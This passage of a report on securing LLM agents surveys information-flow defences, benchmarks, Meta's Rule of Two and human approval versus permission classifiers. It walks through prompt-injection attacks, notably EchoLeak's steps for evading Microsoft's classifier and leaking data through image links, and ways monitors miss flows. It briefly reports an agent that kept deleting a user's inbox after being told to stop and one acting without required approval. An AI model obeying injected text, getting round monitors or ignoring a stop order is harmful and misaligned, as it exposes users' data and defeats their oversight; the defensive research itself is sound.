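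| Send the invoice to the accountant | Untrusted, user only | Blocks it for the same reasons. |

The model followed all of the stranger's instructions, but no passwords leaked. The harness also blocked the user's own request because it can't distinguish the two messages by their labels. It has to either stop or ask the user.

### Keeping the text away from the planner

One defense is to keep hostile text from reaching the model that chooses the steps. In what Willison named the Dual LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and requests tool calls, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The harness stores that text in variables and gives the privileged model only their names. The privileged model can then pass a variable to a tool without reading the text inside.

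Google DeepMind's system CaMeL builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and asks the quarantined model to extract details such as a name or an address. It also tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, short policy functions inspect the tags and allow or deny the call. Hostile text can't add a step to the plan, though it can still change the value of a variable.

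CaMeL therefore gives up part of what defines level 3. The model writes a new program for each request, but once the program is running, the model can react to what the tools return only through branches it wrote in advance. This restriction lets other software check the whole plan before it runs. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues does this with a model checker, a program that explores every state a plan can reach. Before the assistant calls any tools, the checker could reject a plan that takes a message's recipient from an untrusted source. It may also reject some safe plans, because it only approximates loops.

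In FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planner still chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data whose label is stricter than the current context's, the harness puts that data in a variable and shows the planner the rest. The planner can send the variable to the quarantined model or open it, in which case the planner's own context takes on the variable's label.

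With FIDES, the inbox search returns two senders and a set of variables. If the mail server authenticates sender addresses, the harness can label those addresses as trusted, and the planner can pick out the printing firm's mail without reading any untrusted text. The planner then looks up the accountant's address in a contacts file that outsiders can't edit, and requests a message to that address with the invoice variable attached. The planner never sees the instruction to find passwords, and because its decision and the recipient are both trusted, the harness sends the message.

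Some tasks depend on an email's content, such as creating a calendar event only if somebody has proposed a meeting. The planner can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, and the harness restricts the reply to those two values because a free-text reply could carry a new injection. A hostile email can then influence the plan by only one bit, which a designer may tolerate.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. With the policies switched off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could read a variable containing an attack and then keep acting. No attacks succeeded against the plain agent either once the harness checked labels, so hiding text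 in variables mainly helps the agent complete more tasks under those checks. In the Slack tasks, adding the policy checks cut the plain agent's completion rate from 93% to 20%, while FIDES with the same kind of checks completed 48%. In the travel tasks, the plain agent with checks completed 73% and FIDES only 41%, because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o made mistakes with the variables.

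In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework for developers, as Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced.

### How often the agent has to ask

Completion rates alone make these systems look less useful than undefended agents. Kolluri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind FIDES, argue that this comparison is unfair. An undefended agent in real use would typically ask a person to approve every consequential call, whereas the harness in a labelled system needs to ask only about calls that fail a policy. They propose two measures of this difference.

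Let *n* be the number of tasks and *S* the set of tasks the agent completes. Let *vᵢ* be the number of calls in task *i* that a person would have to approve because the policy doesn't clear them. HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate".

HITL load = Σ *vᵢ*, summed over the tasks in *S*

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks in *S* with *vᵢ* ≤ *k*) / *n*

TCR@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k calls to a human, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without asking anyone. HITL load is the total number of these calls. An agent that completes three tasks out of four, with 0, 1 and 3 calls, has a HITL load of 4, a TCR@0 of 25%, a TCR@1 of 50% and a TCR@3 of 75%.

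The team also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the tool descriptions include the policy for each call and the planner tracks its own context's label. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. The harness enforces the same policies as in FIDES, so a planner that reasons badly causes more interruptions but can't bypass a check.

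The AgentDojo results below are averages over five runs. The "plain" agent asks about every consequential call, and the "plain with labels" agent asks only about calls that fail a policy.

| Agent | GPT-4o: HITL load | GPT-4o: TCR@0 | o3-mini: HITL load | o3-mini: TCR@0 | GPT-5: HITL load | GPT-5: TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59.4 | 28.0% | 48.2 | 24.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Plain with labels | 39.4 | 38.4% | 32.4 | 35.5% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
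| FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 23.8 | 42.5% | 16.4 | 59.1% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Labels alone cut interruptions by between a fifth and a third without changing how many tasks the agent completed. With GPT-5, the newest model tested, Prudentia interrupted its user about once for every ten or eleven completed tasks, while the plain agent did so about three times for every four tasks. Prudentia also completed more tasks overall, 80% compared with 72%.

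Kolluri and colleagues conclude that Prudentia consistently lowers HITL load compared with the alternatives, but with GPT-4o, FIDES had a third of Prudentia's load and a higher TCR@0. Part of the gap in load arises because the measure counts only completed tasks and FIDES completed fewer (56% against 61%), but that can't explain the gap in TCR@0. The more likely reason is that planning around labels requires a strong reasoning model, in which case the approach should do better with late-2026 models than with any in the table.

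WASP, the other benchmark, tests agents that operate a web browser on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted the plain agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which also never needed to ask for approval and completed at least as many tasks. The tasks were close to ideal for Prudentia, though, because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, and an agent can do both without reading what anyone has written.

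No attack succeeded in the AgentDojo test either, but that result depends partly on the assumption that, when a call failed the policy, a person would approve it if it was legitimate and refuse it if it came from an attacker. The policy guarantees that the harness stops and asks, but the outcome then depends on how well people review such requests.

### Endorsing a mail once or approving ten calls

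One way Prudentia reduces interruptions is by asking the user to endorse untrusted text. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential call. If the planner opens the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the harness relabels the text as trusted, the context stays trusted, and the ten calls run without further approval.

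If the mail is malicious and the user endorses it anyway, perhaps because the instructions are in text styled to be invisible, the harness will treat the attacker's words as if the user had typed them. All ten calls run, and nothing restricts them to the items the user saw on the list. The same endorsement can also release private files, because a trusted context is enough to satisfy the policy for sending data out. With ten separate approvals, the user would at least have seen each recipient and had ten chances to object, though they might have been paying little attention by the tenth.

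HITL load counts an endorsement and an approval as one interruption each, although an endorsement can allow far more. A low load is good evidence that an agent rarely interrupts its user, but it doesn't measure how much depends on each answer. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent for confidentiality, a single request to relabel private data as public, because they judged that whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

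Approval of a single call can also be too broad. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the monitor then allows the next message of any kind. Before the plan sends the reply, the model follows instructions in a hostile email and sends out private data under the user's approval. The monitor then rejects the real reply because the approval has been used. Tying the approval to the exact text and recipient prevents this, but an attacker who can observe when messages go out can still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply.

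### What the proof assumes and leaves out

The argument for FIDES and Prudentia assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted. It doesn't apply if the user is the attacker or a tool's description contains hidden instructions. It also assumes that the labels and policies are correct, and even a careful developer can get these wrong.

Labels fail when something looks more trustworthy than it is. Dongol gives the example of the user's own calendar, which can't count as a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders. Similarly, the mail assistant might save a sentence from a stranger's mail and read it back a week later as its own note, so the memory system has to store the label with the text.

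Policies fail when they overlook a way for data to leave, for example by treating web fetches as harmless although the requested URL can contain private data. Displaying an answer can also leak data if the display loads an image from an attacker's server. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested 33 working attack variants against several policy monitors. A monitor with naive checks on each call's arguments would have admitted 18 variants, a hardened version would have admitted 6, and one that limited each call to what the task needed would have admitted 1. The harness also has to see every call, so the guarantee doesn't hold for an agent that operates a browser outside the harness.

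Even if every assumption holds, the proof doesn't cover harm from the planner's ordinary mistakes. If the planner misreads the request and picks the wrong accountant, the message still goes out because the planner's context is trusted. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent changed the password because one amount was large, without opening the subject lines it needed to judge properly, and this broke no policy.

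False text is another problem, because the stranger's forged invoice can work without any instruction reaching the planner. If sender addresses aren't authenticated, the planner has to rely on the quarantined model to identify which of the two mails contains the real invoice, and the stranger's text may lead that model to choose the forgery. The assistant then sends the forged invoice to the right accountant, who may pay it. A stricter policy could require the attachment to be trusted as well, but the genuine invoice also came from outside and would fail too. False text can also distort summaries, since FIDES treats answers to the user as inconsequential and doesn't check them.

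A similar trick threatens confidentiality when the user is writing to the attacker. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that a hostile email can manipulate the quarantined model while it drafts a reply. If that model has also seen private files, the draft may contain them in encoded form. The trusted action policy allows the message because the planner's context was trusted when it chose to reply. Requiring outgoing data to satisfy both policies would stop the leak, but would also block or escalate more messages.

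Aljumaily and colleagues measured how often attacks still succeed against two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. With their strictest monitor in place, the models requested the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, respectively, and the monitor let 1.3% and 7.7% succeed. Every success came from the same task, in which the agent had permission to write a status report and wrote a false one. No check on tools or recipients could have caught this, because only the content was wrong. The true success rate is probably higher, because the attacks used fixed wording and the scoring missed paraphrased lies.

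FIDES guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms into an outgoing message. An attacker may still learn something by seeing which calls the agent makes. If the agent accepts a meeting only when a private file shows that the user is free, its acceptance reveals part of the file. A rule that also prevented such leaks would forbid almost any visible action after the agent has read something private.

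### Cost and coverage in practice

The join rule can only make labels stricter, so in a long task they tend to drift towards untrusted and secret until the harness blocks nearly everything. Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it for groups of agents that share a task of up to 20 tool calls and remember every label they encounter. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

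The share fell when agents could talk to each other directly instead of through intermediaries, when there were more of them, and when one or two agents handled all the sensitive calls. With direct links, though, the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Even an idealized layout with exactly the connections each task needed left a good deal of creep. The simulation used no language model, and a call under a sensitive label isn't necessarily blocked, so the figures don't show how many tasks would fail. But the need for a way to relax labels doesn't depend on those figures. The join rule can only make labels stricter, so a person's endorsement or a reliable automatic method has to relax them.

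Automatic methods try to work out which inputs influenced an output and keep only those inputs' labels. *Sightline* (2026) reports that its method removed more label creep than six of the seven alternatives it tested, let no attack call through an integrity policy, and kept the labels on almost all the attack data. That last result is a measured rate, so a harness that drops labels based on such an estimate makes its guarantee partly statistical again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests a more conservative approach, in which a verified signature on a document or code change could justify a less restrictive label.

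The loss of usefulness varies with the model and the task. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77% on AgentDojo tasks for CaMeL, against 84% for an undefended system. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks against each defence, found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but that on four of the five models tested it also lost the most usefulness when there was no attack.

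Fixing the plan in advance is hardest when the agent works by looking at a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type in ordinary applications. Plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, because the planner had to write a fallback for every pop-up and login page the agent might meet. Of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, the system completed 57% when at least one of five attempts had to succeed, and 28% on a single attempt. No attack could add a step to the plan, but a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement could make the agent follow the planned branch for closing cookie banners and click the attacker's link.

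Protection also uses more computation. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the CaMeL design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The FIDES design used 29.6 times as many because it sends the planner the whole history again at every step. With GPT-4o, an AgentDojo banking task cost an average of 3.9 US cents with Prudentia and 0.4 cents with the plain agent with labels, although Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce Prudentia's cost. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the running time of such methods as a serious obstacle for agents that have to respond quickly.

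The evidence on coverage is less reassuring. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with its own tracker, NeuroTaint, on scenarios in which untrusted data did or didn't influence a later action. FIDES missed 25 of the 30 cases in which the influence passed between sessions or between agents. It also missed 23 of the 40 in which the data affected only the choice of action, a kind of flow that explicit secrecy does not guarantee to stop. It wrongly flagged 94 of the 140 scenarios with no influence. NeuroTaint did far better on all three measures, but its own developers designed the test. A standing assistant that keeps notes from one day to the next would depend heavily on flows between sessions, which FIDES mostly missed.

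## What does read-only access protect, and what does permission to act add?

Information-flow control takes effort to build and blocks some legitimate work. Giving the agent only tools that read is simpler. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for connecting agents to business software, classes such tools as typically low risk but puts bulk exports in the highest tier. The low rating is about right for integrity but a poor guide to confidentiality, because an agent can give data away without changing anything.

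### A credential that can only read

Suppose the mail assistant's developer wants it to read the inbox, search the files and fetch web pages, but not change anything. The weakest method is to tell the model not to make changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a warning in the prompt removes none of an agent's capabilities, in discussing an incident where an agent could reach both a database and the data needed to recover it.

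Leaving the write tools off the harness's list is better, but only if every remaining tool does no more than its name suggests. A file search that runs as a shell command might also be able to delete files. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) studies "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. A skill can declare which tools it uses, but the paper assumes that this declaration restricts nothing, because the permission settings of the software running the agent determine which operations go through.

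The strongest way to enforce read-only access is to put the limit in the credential. The mail server issues the harness a token that permits only reading, and refuses any request made with that token to send, move or delete mail. Zhu and colleagues enforce such limits with a gateway in front of the application. The gateway shows the agent a tool only if the agent's credential covers every permission the tool needs, and denies any call not explicitly allowed.

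A read-only token prevents the assistant from changing anything in the mailbox, which extends the earlier guarantee about sending. This holds even if the harness has a bug, as long as the mail server enforces the read-only limit and the harness holds no broader credential.

An assistant with read-only access to a mailbox and files can still act through its web tool. Requesting a page isn't supposed to change anything, but some links in emails confirm a subscription or accept an invitation as soon as somebody opens them. The read-only guarantee therefore covers the mailbox and the files, and extends to the web only if the harness also restricts which pages the assistant may open.

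### A way out without a send tool

Even if a model cannot compose web addresses and can open only links it has found on a page, it can still leak a little private data through its choice of links. Suppose an attacker's page contains a hundred numbered links. The model can give away a four-digit PIN by opening two of them in order, the first for the first two digits and the second for the last two. The harness therefore also has to check where the links come from.

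An assistant may not even need a web tool. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. They called it EchoLeak. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note in their analysis of the public record. The finders' own account, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), describes how the data got out anyway:

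1. The attacker sends an employee a long email. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention AI, which got them past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections.
2. The email repeats the instructions under many headings, such as guides to onboarding or leave of absence, so that Copilot's search will retrieve it for all sorts of questions.
3. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The instructions tell it to take the most sensitive information in its context and attach it to an address on the attacker's server.
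4. Copilot puts this address in its answer as the source of an image. Microsoft's filter removed external links written in the usual notation, but missed a variant that gives the address on a separate line.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved domains, but one of these hosts a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch any address passed to it. The service's request delivers the data to the attacker.

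Anything in Copilot's context could leak this way, including the whole chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, files and Teams. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee only had to use Copilot normally. The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't name it as a source.

Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft rated the impact on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none. The low integrity rating fits the attack better than Ravia's conclusion that Copilot's "data integrity" was completely compromised, because every step in Ravia's account discloses data without altering a record. "Low" also seems fairer than "none", since the attacker controls part of Copilot's answer.

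Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11, and customers did not have to do anything. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, and that new options reportedly keep external messages out of its context in certain situations. Excluding external messages makes Copilot somewhat less useful, because they sometimes contain the answer.

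Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists more than a dozen products with similar leaks. In almost every case the vendor responded promptly, generally by blocking the route the data took. A blocked route stays blocked whatever the model writes, but each fix covers only the routes somebody has thought of. Microsoft has since fixed at least two more information-disclosure flaws in M365 Copilot, listed in its *CVE 2026 42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

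Reviewing Copilot's tools one by one would not have revealed a way to send data to a stranger, because the browser provided it. So to protect confidentiality, the boundary has to include whatever displays the answer.

A display that shows only plain text would have stopped EchoLeak, but a person would still read the assistant's answer and could act on it. Aim's first version of the attack used a link that the employee had to click, and an attacker could also make the assistant advise its reader to paste a contract into a "verification" page. The invoice email that Barracuda described, with its false payment details, didn't need to send any data out. In both cases a person with full permissions does the damage, so limiting the assistant's credentials can't prevent it.

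### Blocking the dangerous tool

An agent with permission to act can do such damage itself. One response is to block only its most dangerous write tool. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of doing this for agents that help run computer networks.

In each test, a model receives a task from an operator, along with a ticket, log, chat message or similar text, and chooses one of six simulated tools. Three read routine data, one reads the sensitive map of the internal network, one opens an incident ticket, and one changes a device's configuration.

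Of the benchmark's 130 scenarios, 80 hide an attack in the text. Half of these attacks are crude orders to ignore policy, and the other half imitate authority, for example with a fake approval from a manager or an urgent notice from a vendor. Another 40 contain no attack, and in the remaining 10 the configuration change has genuine approval. Three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) each ran all the scenarios, giving 240 attack instances and 30 approved changes.

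| Defence | Unsafe actions across all attacks | Success of attacks aimed at sensitive reads | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 91.7% | 30 of 30 |
| Configuration tool blocked | 5.0% | 100% | 0 of 30 |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

Blocking the configuration tool left a failure rate of 5%. All 12 failures were queries of the network map, which corresponds to four scenarios run on three models. The benchmark contained no other attacks of that kind, so the defence stopped none of them. The 5% therefore reflects the share of attacks that involved reading rather than writing. If half the attacks had targeted the map, the failure rate would presumably have been 50%. The benchmark also counts the query itself as unsafe, even if the agent has no way to pass the map on.

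Blocking the tool also prevented the agent from doing its most important job, carrying out approved changes. The check in the last row avoids this by comparing each proposed change with a record in a separate change-management system. The change runs only if the record shows approval, the maintenance window is open, a change request number exists, and the tool, device and new configuration all match. A fake approval in a ticket has no effect because the check does not use the ticket. In a further test without a model, the check accepted ten valid requests and rejected all 90 that had at least one wrong field.

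Shayoni and colleagues give an upper confidence limit of 1.58% for the result of 0 in 240. That limit matters little for configuration changes, because no attack scenario came with a valid approval record. The code had to refuse every such change, and ten thousand more attacks of the same kind would also have failed. The protection depends on the assumption that an attacker can't alter the records. If an intruder can write to the change-management system, or an employee approves the wrong change there, the check will let a harmful change through. Shayoni and colleagues describe the rule for sensitive reads in much less detail, so that part of the result is harder to apply to another system.

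The figures for defences that rely on the model don't transfer well to agents in late 2026. All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and their results differed greatly. With Spotlighting, which puts markers around untrusted text, the unsafe rate was 48.75% for Qwen and 1.25% for Llama. The attacks were also fixed texts. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which fixed attacks beat Spotlighting 28% of the time and automated attacks that adapted to it succeeded 99% of the time.

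Each NetInjectBench test also ends after one tool call. When an agent makes calls in a loop, a harmless-looking log search can return hostile text that steers the next call, and the benchmark has no scenario for this. The loop gives an attacker more chances, so the single-step design probably makes the model-based defences look better than they would in use.

### Three ingredients for a theft

NetInjectBench treats the sensitive read as the harm, but an attacker also has to get the data out to steal it. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination that makes this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If any one is missing, the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to give the agent instructions, or no way to get the data out.

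The inbox gives the mail assistant two of the three, since it is private and anyone can write to it. Willison describes an official GitHub connector that supplied all three by itself. It could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

More often, the capabilities an attack needs come from different tools, and reviewing each tool on its own will miss the combination. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories and found two cases in which skills that looked harmless separately made an attack possible when combined. In one case, one skill retrieved past conversations and another sent Slack messages. They confirmed both cases with working attacks. Willison warns that vendors can fix their own products but cannot protect users who mix tools themselves.

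The trifecta covers only theft. Other harmful actions require only that the agent reads untrusted content and can change something that matters. Suppose the mail assistant can read the inbox and delete messages but can't communicate with the outside. Without that part of the trifecta, a stranger can't use the assistant to steal the user's mail, but can still get it to empty the mailbox.

### The Rule of Two, applied to the mail assistant

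Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. It borrows its form from a rule for programmers of the Chromium browser, dating from 2019, which Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025) quotes: code may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
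- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation. Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically". That is true only when something outside the model keeps at least one of the properties out of the session, and the rule leaves the choice of mechanism to the developer.

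**Untrusted input and private data.** The assistant has strict read-only access. It reads all mail and searches the files, but it can't send mail or fetch web pages, and its answers appear as plain text. A stranger who sends an email can distort the assistant's summary but can't change a record or make the assistant send one out.

Meta's example, a hypothetical "Email-Bot", is less restrictive. It may still send mail to trusted recipients, or to anyone once a person has checked the draft. A fixed list of recipients stops the assistant from sending the user's files directly to a stranger. But the stranger can still make it send a trusted accountant a false invoice, or a letter from the user's doctor that the accountant should never see.

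**Private data and action.** The harness lets in only mail from senders the user has chosen and turns off web fetching. The assistant may then search the files and send mail freely. Security depends on the filter. The mail server has to authenticate senders, and even then an attacker may take over a friend's account, or a friend may forward a stranger's message with the hidden instructions intact. The filter also blocks legitimate mail, such as an invoice from a new supplier.

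Combining untrusted input with permission to act, but without private data, barely suits a mail assistant, because a normal inbox is private. The developer could instead connect the assistant to a public enquiries address that holds nothing confidential, let it fetch web pages and reply, and give it no access to files. Meta's comparable example is a research agent that uses a browser with no saved logins. The user's request is still in the agent's context and may be sensitive. Meta accepts this exception and advises telling users how the agent might share their data.

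An assistant with all three capabilities can read any mail, search the files and send mail to anyone. One spam message can make it forward private mail to the attacker, which is the attack Meta uses to motivate the rule. Most users would also want this version, because it can find an invoice from a new supplier, look up the accountant's address and forward the invoice without help.

Meta allows an agent to change from one pair to another during a session. The mail assistant might first compare printing prices on the web, with no access to private data. Before the assistant opens the files, the harness would have to remove the web and send tools permanently, as with the fence that Dongol analysed.

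Saved notes can defeat a limit that applies to one session at a time. Suppose the assistant saves a note about a stranger's mail and loads it the next day, in a session that accepts only trusted mail and may send private files. Under its settings, the session has two of the three properties, access to private data and the ability to send it, but the note adds the third, exposure to untrusted content.

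### Is untrusted input safe without private data?

Meta's original diagram of the rule labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected to calling untrusted input plus the ability to change state safe, because that pair can do harm even when no private systems or data are involved. He added that an exception for one pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without that property may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

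The reply defends the rule by relying on a broad meaning of "sensitive". A mail account that sends in the user's name is surely a sensitive system, since a stranger who controls it can send fraudulent orders to the user's suppliers. On Ayzenberg's reading, the public enquiries assistant therefore has all three properties if it replies from a real company address, even though it can't read any private files. A developer who took "sensitive" to mean "confidential" would count only two. Someone therefore has to decide which systems would cause harm if a stranger controlled them before counting the properties.

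An agent in a sandbox with internet access can also harm other people, for example by sending spam or flooding someone else's website, without touching anything its user cares about. Ayzenberg's definition covers only consequences for the agent's user, and Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule doesn't address.

Meta also lists agents' mistakes, excessive privileges and false statements in agents' answers among the limits of its Rule of Two. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to the older principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires. The mail assistant shows why both are necessary. A version that can read and delete all the company's files but sees only trusted mail satisfies the Rule of Two, yet if the sender filter fails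 once, an attacker can reach all those files.

### What each combination keeps

The table assumes that software outside the model enforces every stated limit. It also assumes that the attacker can send messages to the inbox or publish web pages, and controls everything the model writes after reading them. "Lost" means no enforced limit stops the attacker, although a well-trained model often would.

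| What the mail assistant can access and do | Private data stays private | Records and outgoing mail stay correct | The answer stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads any mail and private files; no web, no sending, plain-text answers | Kept, unless a misled reader passes data on | Kept | Lost |
| The same, plus web fetching or images that load by themselves | Lost | Kept, except where opening a link changes something | Lost |
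| Reads any mail and private files; can move and delete mail; no way out | Kept, unless a misled reader passes data on | Lost | Lost |
| Reads any mail and private files; sends only to fixed recipients | Kept from outsiders, but recipients may see too much | Lost | Lost |
| Reads any mail and private files; sends to anyone | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Reads only mail from chosen senders, and private files; sends to anyone | Kept while the sender filter holds | Kept while the sender filter holds | Kept while the sender filter holds |
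| Reads public enquiries, no private data; replies from a real company address | Only the user's own request is at risk | Lost | Lost |
| Reads public enquiries, no private data; sends only inside a sandbox | Kept, if nothing leaves the sandbox | Kept for every system outside the sandbox | Lost |

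## How much protection does human approval give?

Many scales, including Reavis's and the AWS matrix, treat an agent that asks before each action as safer than one that acts on its own within limits. This ranking is right if the person reads every request, understands it and refuses the bad ones. When several teams tested this in 2026, people refused between about one in twenty and about three in four bad requests, depending on how many requests they had already seen, how the software presented them and how common bad requests were.

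### What the prompt enforces

An approval prompt asks a person to accept or refuse one proposed action before it runs. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. They count user approval as deterministic enforcement, alongside checks in ordinary code. That is fair for the pause before the action, as long as the harness enforces it, but nothing enforces what the user answers.

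Products don't always pause for approval when their settings suggest they will. In Michael and Roesner's walkthroughs in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, despite being under its "Needs approval" setting. Users could rule this out only by blocking the tool entirely.

A request for confirmation made only in the prompt gives even less protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued after being told to stop.

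### People against a classifier

When software asks for approval too often, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this for agents. It announced that from August 14, new sessions of the coding agent on most plans would use "auto mode", in which a language model classifier decides on permissions instead of the user being asked for each one.

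Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which file reads, searches and edits inside the project run without a check, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's other text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results so that text from a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about only those. Another filter scans tool results and warns the agent about text that looks like an injection. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

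For the comparison with people, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

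The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
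| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused 6, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognize as harmful. An inattentive second reviewer therefore adds even less protection than their own catch rate suggests.

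The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

### Approval in everyday use

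Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reader might approve nearly as many, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. It is more informative to compare prompts with Claude's plans for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. A plan describes something the user cares about in ordinary language, while a permission prompt is often one line of shell code. But users can also reject a plan simply to ask for a better one, so the 39% includes differences of taste as well as errors caught.

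By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. For nearly all of them, the rule covered either every command or an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules because they would let commands bypass its classifier. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. So an agent that a scale rates as "a person approves each action" may be running with hardly any approval.

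*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

Users also rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use agents, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, where version control can usually undo an edit. It wouldn't help much with the mail assistant, because a bad message would already be sent by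 the time the user noticed it.

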